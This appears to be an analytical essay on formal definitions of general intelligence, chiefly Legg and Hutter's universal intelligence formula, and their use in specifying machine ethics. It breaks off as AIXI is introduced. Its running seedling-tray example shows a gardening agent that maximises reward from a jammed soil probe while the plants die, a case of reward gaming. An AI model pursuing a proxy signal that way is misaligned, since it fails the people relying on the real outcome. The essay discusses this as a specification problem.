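# Formal definitions of general intelligence and their use in specifying machine ethics

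## What it means to specify the ethics of a generally intelligent machine

Specifying a machine's ethics means stating what it ought and ought not to do, precisely enough that engineers can build to the statement and other people can check the result. This can be manageable for a machine with one narrow task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only choose chess moves. Anyone who knows the rules can check whether each move was legal and who won, and a chess move cannot deceive a customer or injure a bystander. A machine that pursues goals in many kinds of situations, including some that its designers never listed, needs an ethics that covers the unlisted situations too.

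*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2014 handbook chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, points out that Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves. Chess has too many positions for anyone to enter a good move for each, and a table of the programmers' own preferred moves would have played no better than they did. They could still be justifiably confident that Deep Blue's moves would tend to steer the game towards a win. So even in chess the programmers' assurance was about consequences, and it was usable because the rules define a win exactly and nothing outside the board counts.

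The designers of a generally intelligent machine cannot foresee every situation it will meet. Engineers who design a nuclear reactor can list the things that could go wrong inside it, such as a failed valve or an overheating core, and make each one harmless. A toaster is designed with bread in mind, so a cloth put in the slot may catch fire. Bostrom and Yudkowsky argue that for a machine that works in thousands of contexts, there may be no compact description of good behaviour at the level of particular acts. Its designers have to ask for acts whose consequences do not harm humans, which is effective only if the machine works out the consequences of what it does. Since nobody can test the machine in every setting, whoever checks it must examine what it is trying to bring about. The argument seems right as far as it goes, but "do not harm humans" leaves most of the ethics unspecified, including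 what counts as harm.

Teaching the machine by example does not remove the difficulty. Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023) observe in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents* that a system that has memorised many correct moral decisions is not guaranteed to decide correctly in other cases.

### Agents, environments and goals

Formal work on general intelligence describes a machine as an *agent* that repeatedly receives observations from an *environment* and sends back actions. Suppose a machine tends a tray of seedlings. Each morning a probe in the soil reads "dry" or "moist", and the machine either waters or waits. The machine is the agent, and the soil, probe and seedlings are the environment. The tray starts dry, and one watering keeps the soil moist for the next two mornings. The sequence of readings and actions up to a given morning is the *history*.

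A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action for every possible history. "Water when the probe reads dry" is a policy. So is "water unless you watered yesterday", which requires more of the history than today's reading. A designer who writes down the right action for a dozen cases has specified only a small part of a policy, because a complete one also covers histories the designer did not foresee.

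The *reward* is a number that the agent receives each turn. Suppose the probe sends 1 on a moist morning and 0 on a dry one. Over thirty mornings, watering when the probe reads dry earns 20, because the soil dries out every third day. Watering unless the machine watered yesterday earns 29, losing only the first morning. A reinforcement learner, a program that adjusts its policy by trial and error to accumulate reward, would come to favour the second policy with enough months of practice.

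A *utility function* scores whole histories or states of the world. The grower's might be the number of seedlings alive at the end of the month. The machine doesn't receive this number during the month, but it receives a reward every morning. Reward and utility usually rise and fall together. But if the probe jams at "moist" before the first morning, a machine that waters only on a dry reading never waters, collects 30 points, and leaves a tray of dead seedlings. Its reward is higher than in any month with a working probe, and the grower's utility is zero. A reinforcement learner trains on signals like the probe's readings, which can diverge from the outcomes that people who write an ethics for a machine mostly care about.

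Since the reward comes from the environment, an experimenter can give the same agent a different task by changing only the environment. A chess environment would reward wins, and a driving environment would reward safe arrivals. An experimenter can therefore measure how well one agent does across a great many environments, and doing well across them is roughly what people mean by general intelligence.

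### Kolmogorov complexity

Anyone who wants to combine an agent's results across many environments has to decide how much each environment counts. One answer is to count simple environments for more, and that requires a measure of simplicity. Take two strings of binary digits, each a million digits long, that begin like this:

- 010101010101010101010101…
- 110100010111001010001101…

The top string alternates to the end, so a one-line program can print it by writing "01" half a million times. The bottom string came from tossing a coin. Almost certainly, no program much shorter than the string can print it, because the program has to contain the digits in some form.

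The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. In symbols,

$$K(x) = \min_p \{\, \ell(p) : U(p) = x \,\}$$

where $x$ is the string, $p$ ranges over programs, $\ell(p)$ is the length of a program in bits, and $U$ is the *reference machine*, the universal computer that runs the programs. The alternating string has a low $K$ and the coin-toss string has a $K$ of about a million.

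Most strings are like the coin-toss string. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ digits but fewer than $2^{n-k}$ programs shorter than $n-k$ digits, and each program prints at most one string. The share of strings that a program can shorten by more than $k$ digits is therefore below $2^{-k}$, which for $k = 20$ is less than one in a million. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) lists this bound among the basic properties of $K$. Tosses of a biased coin produce an intermediate case, a string whose complexity still grows in proportion to its length, but by less than one bit per toss.

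Definitions of intelligence that rely on $K$ have two further problems. The value of $K$ depends somewhat on the choice of reference machine, and no program can compute $K$ for every string.

An environment also has a complexity, because a program can describe how it responds. A few lines of code are enough to describe the seedling tray. If the soil dried out according to a century of local weather records, the program would have to include those records. *Universal intelligence*, a formula that sums an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, uses $K$ to give simpler environments more weight.

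### Machine ethics and Moor's four kinds of agent

*Machine ethics* is the study of how to make machines act on ethical considerations. It differs from the older field of computer ethics, which deals mainly with how people use computers. In *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017) describe the main concern of machine ethics as the engineering question of how to build autonomous systems that uphold the values of the society around them. They also note that existing moral philosophy fits this task poorly. Philosophers wrote their theories for human agents, who can use common sense to apply general advice, but a machine needs an algorithm.

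In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) survey 49 papers, covering 48 machines, that report building an ethical machine or describe one in enough detail to build. They think the work needs both philosophers and computer scientists, because philosophers working alone tend to produce theories too abstract to implement, and computer scientists working alone may implement a theory they have misread.

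Researchers often use the term *artificial moral agent*. Vijayaraghavan and Badea use it for a program that can act or decide morally with some autonomy, while other authors require much more. A common starting point is the classification that the philosopher James Moor proposed in 2006 and explained for a general audience in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*.

An *ethical-impact agent* is any agent whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Moor's examples are a digital watch that helps its owner keep appointments and the robot camel jockeys in Qatar, which reduce the demand for child jockeys.

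An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. A cash machine has to hand out the right amount, and a cockpit device warns pilots when the ground is near. Their designers thought about honesty and the value of life and built in the appropriate behavior, but neither machine represents these values. Vices can also be built in, as in Moor's example of a home computer that a virus has turned into a sender of spam.

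An *explicit ethical agent* identifies and processes ethical information about a variety of situations and works out what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor's fictional example is Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. He adds that a household robot that took the laws literally might have to roam the world preventing accidents, because they forbid letting humans come to harm through inaction. Engineers have built more modest examples. Charisi and colleagues describe a software agent that has a ranked list of principles, such as doing no harm and not damaging property, and chooses the available action that is least unethical by that ranking. The agent relies on other components to identify which principles each action would breach.

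A *full ethical agent* makes ethical judgements across a wide range of situations and can often justify them. It also has consciousness, intentionality (having thoughts about something) and free will, which people usually ascribe to one another as moral beings. Normal adult humans are the standard example.

Moor recommends aiming for explicit ethical agents because he thinks full agents are too distant a target and implicit ones too modest. Implicit design is also less suited to a general machine because built-in reflexes cover only the dangers a designer has thought of. But explicit principles are not enough on their own. According to Charisi and colleagues, rule-based methods work best in limited domains where designers can predict the contexts in which a machine will make decisions. A general machine, by definition, also operates outside such domains.

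Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, grants that one agent can belong to several kinds and that implicit and explicit agents may in some cases differ only in degree. Tolmeijer and colleagues raise the more serious objection that Moor never defines a moral agent, so his scheme cannot settle whether an aircraft's autopilot is an agent at all. The classification is most useful as a description of how ethics gets into a machine, and the criteria for moral agency need separate treatment. Czyszczoń (2025) returns to the four kinds to ask whether they still help regulators under the European Union's AI Act.

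### What a definition of general intelligence is for

People can write the rules for a cash machine without a theory of intelligence, but a definition of general intelligence can help them specify the ethics of a general machine in three ways. It can determine which machines the specification applies to, give grounds for predicting what a machine will do with any goal people give it, and supply the formal language for writing the ethics.

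Deciding which machines a specification for general intelligence should cover is harder than it may look. Bostrom and Yudkowsky illustrate generality with animals. A bee builds hives and a beaver builds dams, and neither can do the other's work, but a human can learn to do both by watching them. On this view, Deep Blue is like the bee, because it could play chess but not checkers. They concede that human intelligence may not be truly general either, only far more widely applicable than that of other animals. A specification for general machines has to start to apply somewhere between the bee and the human. Vijayaraghavan and Badea meet the same problem when they sort moral agents into single-purpose, multi-purpose and general-purpose ones. They set the multi-purpose class aside because its border with general-purpose agents blurs as agents become capable at more tasks. A definition that assigns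 each machine a number would at least make the border explicit, although someone would still have to choose the number at which the requirements begin.

Designers cannot foresee a general machine's individual acts, but they can predict some of its results. If intelligence means success at achieving goals across many environments, then a highly intelligent machine will probably get a great deal of whatever its goal rewards. Deep Blue's programmers similarly expected it to win without being able to foresee its moves. The same expectation applies when the goal is badly written. A more capable gardener whose goal is a moist reading will be better at obtaining moist readings, but the seedlings will benefit only as long as watering is the way to obtain them. Philosophers disagree about whether great intelligence would lead a machine to notice and correct such a goal. A definition that refers only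 to success at goals gives no reason to expect that it would.

A definition in terms of agents and environments gives the designer several ways to write "keep the seedlings alive". The designer can write it as a reward, but the machine will then pursue a signal that may not reflect whether the seedlings are alive. If the designer writes it as a utility function over states of the world, they must explain how the machine is to judge those states from a soil probe. The designer can also write it as a prohibition on certain policies, but must then specify which ones.

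Some moral distinctions cannot be expressed in the agent-environment framework, because a policy specifies what an agent does after each history but not why. Moor distinguishes between machines that act *from* ethical principles and those that merely act *according to* them, but both kinds could have the same policy. A specification that governs a machine's reasons as well as its conduct therefore has to add something to the agent-environment description.

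The definition of general intelligence has to come first because the ethics will use its vocabulary. The people specifying the ethics start with an informal wording, turn it into a formula, and check the formula for faults, since any fault will pass into the ethics they write with it. They can then decide which machines fall under the specification and which of those count as moral agents. Before writing any ethics, they also need a view on whether a machine that meets the definition would arrive at decent goals unaided, since that determines how much they have to supply. They can state the rest as a goal or as rules, or have the machine learn it from human judgements.

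## Choosing an informal definition of general intelligence

Most informal definitions of general intelligence start from human intelligence and leave out whatever seems peculiar to humans. They differ in what they keep, which matters to anyone specifying a machine's ethics because the same machine can count as highly intelligent under one definition and not intelligent at all under another.

### What the main definitions emphasise

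The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected some seventy definitions of intelligence, and *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) works from ten of them, mostly by psychologists. One calls intelligence the capacity "to learn or to profit by experience", another the ability to solve new problems. All ten describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. Words such as "profit" and "success" imply a goal without specifying it, and the emphasis on learning implies that the individual does not fully know its surroundings in advance. Legg and Hutter combine these points into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They chose the ten because they took a similar view, so the definitions' agreement is weaker evidence of a consensus than it appears.

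Legg and Hutter's informal definition does not list mental abilities. A statement that 52 experts signed does, describing intelligence as involving reasoning, planning, abstract thinking and quick learning, among other things. Legg and Hutter accept that all of these help people reach their goals, but they treat intelligence as the effect of such abilities. A machine might produce the same effect with abilities that humans lack.

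Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), defines general intelligence as the ability to achieve "complex goals in complex environments". Weinbaum and Veitas (2015), in *Open Ended Intelligence*, consider this definition closer to the real world than Legg and Hutter's but the same in its fundamentals. However, a machine that kept a thousand slightly different seedling trays moist would earn some credit for breadth under Legg and Hutter's definition and very little under Goertzel's, because neither the goal nor the trays are complex.

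In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, Wang contrasts minds with ordinary programs, which solve problems by following procedures that someone worked out beforehand. People often manage without such a procedure, or without the time to follow one. He therefore defines intelligence as a system's capacity to adapt to its environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". This condition requires the system to be finite, so it has to ration its processing and memory. The system must also work in real time, so a new task can arrive at any moment and a late answer loses value. Finally, it must be open, with no restriction on the content of the tasks and evidence it may meet.

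Wang defines adaptation as using past experience to prepare for the future within the system's own lifetime, which excludes the evolution of a species. He counts the attempt rather than the outcome, so a system that adjusts sensibly to its past has still adapted even if the future turns out to be very different and the adjustment makes matters worse. Legg and Hutter measure results, so they would give the system no credit for the attempt.

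Other definitions concern how a system acquires skill. The psychologist H. Woodrow defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". The AI researcher François Chollet defines it as *skill-acquisition efficiency*, or how well a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at new tasks.

Definitions of AGI often compare machines with people. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) quotes several examples. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues require a machine to match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". OpenAI's definition refers to autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

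A few definitions require a machine to set its own goals. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (Kriuk, 2026) reserves the word "general" for systems that do so. People easily confuse setting goals with working unsupervised. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) defines autonomy as operating without external guidance, and treats forming objectives as part of goal-directed behaviour instead. For example, a chess program plays a whole game without guidance, but its programmers chose the goal of winning.

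### A chess engine, a language model and an infant

Three cases show the differences. The chess engine resembles Deep Blue, which searched through possible moves and did not learn as it played. The language model has finished training, so its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, no longer change. It can still use whatever appears in the current conversation. The infant is an ordinary baby who cannot yet talk.

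| What the definition asks for | Chess engine | Language model with fixed weights | Infant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieving goals in many environments (Legg and Hutter) | Very little | A good deal, on tasks in text | Little now, much more over a lifetime |
| Achieving complex goals in complex environments (Goertzel) | Some, in one game | A good deal, on tasks in text | Little now |
| Adapting with insufficient knowledge and resources (Wang) | None | Disputable | Yes |
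| Acquiring new skills (Woodrow, Chollet) | None | Some, within a conversation | A great deal |
| Matching a well-educated adult (Hendrycks) | No | In part | No |
| Forming its own goals (Kriuk) | No | Hardly, since users supply the tasks | Yes, increasingly |

The chess engine rates poorly under every definition, but for different reasons. Under Legg and Hutter's wording, it rates poorly because it succeeds in only one environment. An engine that used brute-force search to succeed in thousands of environments would rate highly. Wang would deny intelligence even to that engine if its abilities never changed. He considers the opposite of intelligence to be "having a constant and invariant ability", and he observes that people rarely call it intelligent to solve a problem by trying every possibility.

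The definitions disagree more about the language model. Kriuk doubts that larger models alone will lead to general intelligence, but grants that a current one can write poetry, summarise law and debug programs, often about as well as a competent person. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, this breadth counts towards intelligence, and it doesn't matter that the model's weights are fixed. A model that answers differently after a user corrects it is still following one policy, because the correction is part of the history.

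A language model's fixed weights matter under Wang's definition. Wang criticises machine learning in which training produces a finished model that then follows a set procedure, because such a system has trouble learning piece by piece as events arrive. A language model can pick up an invented word during a conversation, but it loses the word when the conversation ends. Wang's definition does not settle whether to assess the model running in that one conversation, which has adapted within its lifetime, or the model that thousands of people use, which has learned nothing.

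Whether an infant counts as intelligent depends on when the measurement takes place. Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, given that the child adapts quickly but can do much less. Psychologists similarly distinguish *fluid* intelligence, the flexible ability to handle new problems, from *crystallized* intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has accumulated. Legg and Hutter reason that someone who solves a hard problem at once is showing experience, while someone who solves it after a very long time may only have tried a vast number of answers. They conclude that intelligence is learning as quickly as the problem allows. An infant does well by that standard if the measurement runs for years. A definition based on a well-educated adult excludes every infant, which is a problem for a definition modeled on humans.

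### Criteria for a working definition

Wang distinguishes a *dictionary definition*, which describes how people already use a word, from a *working definition*, which a researcher proposes to guide research. A survey can help with the first kind. Monett and Lewis (2018) published preliminary results of one in *Getting Clarity by Defining Artificial Intelligence*, hoping to help the field agree on its goal. They gathered opinions from professionals in several sectors and, by Wang's account, identified hundreds of definitions of intelligence. The invitation, Lewis's *Research survey "Defining (machine) Intelligence"*, allowed anonymous answers and asked recipients to forward it to anyone who might be interested. Respondents therefore selected themselves, so their opinions are poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believe. Even a representative sample would have shown only current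 usage. Wang thinks that in current usage, "artificial intelligence" means whatever AI researchers have been doing, which gives a research project no direction.

Wang judges working definitions by four requirements that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out in 1950 while looking for a definition of probability: similarity to ordinary use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity.

A definition of intelligence that does not resemble ordinary use defines something else. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, gives the example of defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but is not what anyone means by the word. The resemblance can be loose, as in Carnap's example of "fish", a word that covered whales and seals until zoologists found a narrower concept more useful. Wang thinks a definition of intelligence has to include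 normal humans, allow other species and machines to qualify, and exclude an ordinary program that sorts a list.

An exact definition settles where the concept applies, or to what degree. A definition that relies on "mind" or "wisdom" only replaces one unclear word with another. A fruitful definition guides its users, for instance by helping a designer decide which features of human thought to reproduce and which to ignore. Simplicity makes a concept easier to use, and Wang hopes for a few essential features from which the rest follow. The requirements often conflict, and he admits that researchers weight them subjectively, so applying them shows what a definition is good for but not which definition is best overall.

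Wang praises the exactness and simplicity of Legg and Hutter's definition, which they express as a formula, but argues that it departs from ordinary usage. Their theory's ideal agent has unlimited computing power and in effect evaluates every possibility before it acts, whereas every intelligence test he knows of has an explicit or implicit time limit. Legg and Hutter hold that people do not normally judge intelligence by the resources it consumes. Ordinary usage supports each view some of the time, since people admire a quick answer but do not think less of a mathematician who spent seven years on a proof.

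The definition is less exact in its verbal form, since "a wide range" could mean almost anything. Goertzel's version adds the word "complex" twice. Chen warns against giving words such as "broad" and "complex" a significant role in a definition, because readers can interpret them as they like. Goertzel's wording is probably closer to ordinary use, since few people are impressed by success at many trivial tasks, but it is less exact.

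Wang's definition fits infants better than it fits experts. A grandmaster whose play has stopped improving still seems intelligent. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, suggests giving task success a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people talk about animals and human experts. The definition is also inexact about degrees of intelligence. Wang allows that one system can be more intelligent than another by acquiring more forms of knowledge, reorganising it in more complicated ways or adapting more efficiently, but he does not explain how to compare two systems when each is ahead in a different one of these.

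Wang's case for fruitfulness is stronger. He used the definition to design the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS), a program that starts with few skills and learns the rest. NARS records how strongly past evidence supports each belief, can revise this as new evidence arrives, and divides its limited processing time among tasks by priority. These features follow from the assumption that the system will always have too little knowledge and time.

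Definitions based on human abilities are fruitful in a more practical way, because developers can list things that adults do and test a machine on them. But these definitions fit badly with talk of animal or alien intelligence. Wang adds that a field which reserves "intelligence" for problems that only humans can solve loses part of its subject matter each time a computer solves one.

### Whether a definition can take goals for granted

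Weinbaum and Veitas object that goal-based definitions assume a clear boundary between the agent and its surroundings, an environment that exists independently of any observer, an agent that can already choose actions, and a goal by which to judge those actions. Defining a goal already defines a problem to solve, and they argue that general intelligence starts earlier, with forming or identifying problems. Giving the agent every possible goal would not help, because any sequence of actions that serves some goals defeats others.

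They call the earlier process *open-ended intelligence* and model it on cognitive development. An agent, its boundaries and its goals gradually take shape through self-organisation. On this view, a baby forms its aims as it learns to tell objects apart, rather than starting with objectives and looking for ways to meet them.

One part of the objection seems mistaken. Weinbaum and Veitas write that the agent in such definitions can discover how its environment behaves but cannot change it, and Wang makes a similar complaint. But a machine that waters a tray changes the soil. In the formal framework, the rule that gives the environment's response to each history stays fixed, but that rule can describe drastic changes. It can also describe other agents whose aims develop as they interact, provided a program can compute their behaviour.

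The point about goals is harder to answer. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent without goals might be intelligent in some abstract sense, but they say its intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequence. That is a good reason to require a goal when measuring intelligence, but it leaves open where an agent's goals come from. This question matters far more when a machine develops its own goals than when people supply them.

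Open-ended intelligence is not a candidate for the working definition because it fails the requirement of exactness. Weinbaum and Veitas themselves describe it as a concept "that can never be spoken of clearly", and they offer it as a complement to the usual definition. Specification writers can still act on their criticism by requiring designers to state whether and how the machine can acquire new goals.

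### Whether humans are general

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that humans are specialists. If so, definitions that equate general intelligence with human abilities are inconsistent. Their evidence includes Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle with tasks people find easy, such as walking, and do well at some that people find hard, such as chess. They explain the paradox by evolution, which made humans good at what survival required. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but it is not particularly difficult to write a program that plays far better, so in their view he is good at chess only compared with other people.

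Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that this argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They hold that the brain is general in the same sense as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. They suggest that people feel general because they cannot see their own blind spots.

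That answer counts against the claim that humans can learn anything, but it does not make "human-level general intelligence" a contradiction, because generality comes in degrees. A penknife can be a more general tool than a corkscrew without being able to do everything. Chollet calls human intelligence general in a limited sense, much as Bostrom and Yudkowsky do. For the same reason, Chollet's phrase is not the contradiction in terms that Goldfeder and colleagues take it to be.

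Goldfeder and colleagues also require a definition to be feasible and assessable. They reject Legg and Hutter's as unfeasible because no machine with finite resources could do well in every computable environment, and they cite the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which holds that no single algorithm works best on every problem. But Legg and Hutter define a scale, which can be useful even if nothing reaches the top. The theorem also weights all possible problems equally, whereas universal intelligence gives more weight to simpler environments. The objection about assessment is stronger, since Legg and Hutter acknowledge practical difficulties in turning their definition into a working test.

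Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*, which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans do and can fill gaps where humans are incapable. They would measure it by how fast a system adapts to new tasks. Speed is a clearer measure than an ever-growing list of benchmarks, but somebody has to decide which tasks are important. That is partly an ethical judgement, so a specification that used this definition would depend on some of the judgements it was supposed to supply.

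### Prediction and adaptivity

Chen looks for a definition that means the same thing whether it is used to compare two people, two machines or a person with a machine. This rules out some familiar words. "Memory", for example, does not mean quite the same thing for computers and people, because engineers can add memory to a computer but not to a person. Chen applies Carnap's requirements to six candidates: IQ scores, complex problem solving, reward maximisation, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency and prediction. Prediction does best because it explains a great deal and researchers can test it. Its weakness is that an accurate prediction does not by itself produce useful behaviour.

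Chen's solution, the *Extended Predictive Hypothesis*, defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions. Including benefit is sensible, but it brings back the question of goals. The gardening machine with the jammed probe could predict every reading perfectly, but whether it benefits depends on whether "benefit" means reward or living plants. The hypothesis adds an account of how agents succeed to the definition by Legg and Hutter, but it still needs something like the goals in that definition to specify what counts as success.

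Kriuk, in an independently published monograph, focuses on how much a system depends on the people who build it. A *hyperparameter* is a setting that people choose and the system does not learn from data, such as the size of the steps by which a model adjusts its weights in training. Kriuk calls a system adaptive to the extent that it performs competitively on diverse tasks without such settings. Kriuk places adaptive systems at a stage between narrow and general ones, and concedes that no system without hyperparameters exists today.

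On this basis, Kriuk credits large language models with excellent coverage of tasks, partial success at adapting without human help, and almost no ability to change their own structure. For example, a 70-billion-parameter model does not turn into a decision tree when one would suit the problem better. The distinction between covering many tasks and adapting to them is useful, but counting hyperparameters is a doubtful way to measure adaptation. Kriuk counts the choice of a prompt template as a hyperparameter, and by that reasoning a new employee who needs clear instructions would also be less adaptive.

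### Which definition suits a specification of ethics

Specifying a machine's ethics requires a definition of intelligence that covers the machines whose conduct could cause unforeseen harm, and Legg and Hutter's does this best. Wang's definition might exclude a language model with fixed weights, even though such a model can deceive a customer as effectively as one that keeps learning. Definitions that require a machine to form its own goals would exclude most machines that pursue badly written goals for someone else. Legg and Hutter's definition also refers to agents, environments and goals, which are terms needed to specify the ethics.

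Learning still matters under Legg and Hutter's definition. Wang argues that regulators should treat a system whose designers completely determine its behaviour differently from one that gets most of its knowledge, including its moral knowledge, from experience after it starts to run. An inspector can learn much more about the first system than the second from tests before release. A specification based on Legg and Hutter's definition should therefore record separately whether the machine goes on learning. It should also state the period over which to measure success, because a machine that can do little at first but learns, as an infant does, will look harmless in a short test.

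The choice of definition also affects what people expect from machines more intelligent than themselves. If intelligence is the set of problems a system can solve, a machine's set can keep growing long after it passes the human one. If intelligence is a set of principles for making the best of experience, Wang argues, a machine that follows them may solve some problems better than people can but will remain comprehensible, since its designers had to understand the principles to build it. This is less reassuring than it seems, because Deep Blue's designers understood the principles it worked by but still could not predict its moves.

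## Writing the definition as a formula: universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter turn their sentence about achieving goals in a wide range of environments into one formula:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V(\pi, \mu)$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\mu$ is an environment, and $E$ is the set of environments included in the sum. $V(\pi, \mu)$ is the expected total reward from following the policy in that environment, and $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The agent's universal intelligence, $\Upsilon$ (capital upsilon), is the sum of its expected rewards across all environments in $E$, each multiplied by a weight that shrinks as the environment gets more complex.

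### The value of a policy in one environment

The value $V$ stands for the "ability to achieve goals". To define it, Legg and Hutter first had to decide how an agent finds out what its goal is. If designers built the goal in, each agent could have only one. Explaining the goal would require the agent to understand language, and even a dog can't understand such an explanation. They instead use a reward, as animal trainers do, in the form of a number from 0 to 1. The environment determines what is rewarded, so one agent can face any number of goals.

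Chance can affect both the agent's actions and the environment's responses. In one example, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins after a correct guess. With fair coins, "one" is right half the time, but any particular run of the game could go better or worse. $V$ is therefore an average over all the ways the interaction could go.

The timing of rewards also matters. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that soon earns 0.9 every turn with one that explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 every turn. After 100 turns the first agent has about 90 points and the second has 36. After 1,000 turns the second leads by about 936 to 900.

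Researchers in reinforcement learning usually handle this by *discounting*, which makes a reward count for less the later it comes. If each turn of delay multiplies a reward by 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 when it is ten turns away and 0.004 when it is a hundred turns away. An agent that discounts at this rate hardly plans beyond twenty turns. Legg and Hutter decided against a fixed rate because each rate would produce a different measure of intelligence, and for any planning horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. They instead admit only environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, however long the interaction lasts:

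$$V(\pi, \mu) = \mathbf{E}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} r_i\right) \le 1$$

where $r_i$ is the reward on turn $i$ and $\mathbf{E}$ means the expected value. The seedling tray, which gave 1 point for each moist morning, would break this limit. It would satisfy it if each moist morning earned 1/30 of a point for thirty mornings and nothing after that. Watering when the probe reads dry would then have a value of 0.67, and watering unless the machine watered yesterday would have a value of 0.97.

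Under the limit, the environment determines how urgently an agent needs to earn reward. Environments that offer most of their reward early favour agents that learn quickly, while those that offer it late favour agents that plan far ahead.

### Which environments count

The "wide range of environments" becomes $E$, the set of all computable environments that keep reward within the limit. An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each observation and reward after any history. Random coin tosses are computable in this sense because a very short program can output the probability of heads, one half, even though no program can predict the tosses themselves.

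Legg and Hutter wanted the set of environments to be as large as possible. They left out uncomputable environments because nobody could use a computer to test an agent in one, and because most of them have little structure for an agent to learn. They argue that this excludes nothing important, since no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense.

The breadth of $E$ separates general intelligence from skill at one task. Legg and Hutter observe that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people had substantially reworked it.

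### Why simpler environments count for more

The set $E$ contains infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter base the weights on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. An agent needs a principle like this because it doesn't know which environment it is in, and many will fit whatever it has observed so far.

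Intelligence tests already rely on Occam's razor. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers when $k$ runs from 1 to 4, but its next number is 58. Examiners mark 58 wrong, even though it is consistent with the four given numbers. Legg and Hutter conclude that using Occam's razor is part of intelligent behaviour and that a measure of intelligence should reward it on average.

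The formula cannot reward sensible behaviour in every environment. In one game, a questioner points to twenty $10 notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player receives the note after a "yes" and loses it after a "no". By the thirteenth note, a sensible player has learned to say "yes", but a "yes" to the thirteenth note gets the player shot. A player too dim to have noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. This game could be one of the environments in $E$, but a program for it needs extra code to treat the thirteenth note differently. The formula therefore gives the ordinary version more weight, and the sensible player should come out ahead overall.

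The weight is $2^{-K(\mu)}$, so each additional bit in the shortest program that describes an environment halves the environment's weight. This weight is the probability of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. No complete program for the reference machine is the beginning of another, which keeps the sum of all the weights from exceeding 1. Universal intelligence therefore lies between 0 and 1.

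Occam's razor is more convincing as advice to an agent than as a rule for scoring one. An agent that has to guess needs some way to choose between hypotheses, but an examiner who knows which environments a machine will work in could base the score on those. Legg and Hutter want a measure that does not depend on any particular use. Weighting environments by simplicity is reasonable for that purpose, although the exact weights depend on the reference machine.

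The weights depend on an environment's complexity, which is different from its difficulty. An environment could be intricate and still give the maximum reward whatever the agent did. Legg and Hutter weight by complexity because Occam's razor applies to descriptions of the environment, not to how hard it is to do well there. As a result, an agent gets no bonus for succeeding at something complicated. If one environment takes ten more bits to describe than another, it has less than a thousandth of the weight. This weighting is nearly the reverse of Goertzel's definition, which requires an agent to achieve complex goals in complex environments.

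### A worked example

As an invented example, suppose $E$ contained only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits, and the third was chess. (A real description of chess would be far longer.) A generalist earns 0.6 in each environment, while a chess specialist earns 1 at chess and 0 in the other two.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Generalist: reward × weight | Specialist: reward × weight |
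|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.25 | 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.150 | 0 |
| Second | 3 | 0.125 | 0.6 × 0.125 = 0.075 | 0 |
| Third (chess) | 5 | 0.03125 | 0.6 × 0.03125 = 0.019 | 1 × 0.03125 = 0.031 |
| **Universal intelligence** | | | **0.244** | **0.031** |

In a plain average over the three environments, the generalist would score 0.6 and the specialist 0.33, a ratio of less than two to one. The weights raise the ratio to nearly eight to one. The specialist cannot improve its score by playing better, since it already gets the maximum reward in chess.

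But the specialist is still the better chess player. If the third environment were the control of a power station, the operators would care how each machine behaved there, and they couldn't learn that from the specialist's low score. People writing machine ethics can use universal intelligence to decide which machines need rules for unforeseen situations, but a low score is no reason to exempt a machine from rules about its speciality.

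### How AIXI chooses its actions

AIXI is Hutter's ideal agent, the one with the highest possible universal intelligence. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives a simplified version of its rule for choosing the action $a_k$ on turn $k$ of a lifetime of $m$ turns:

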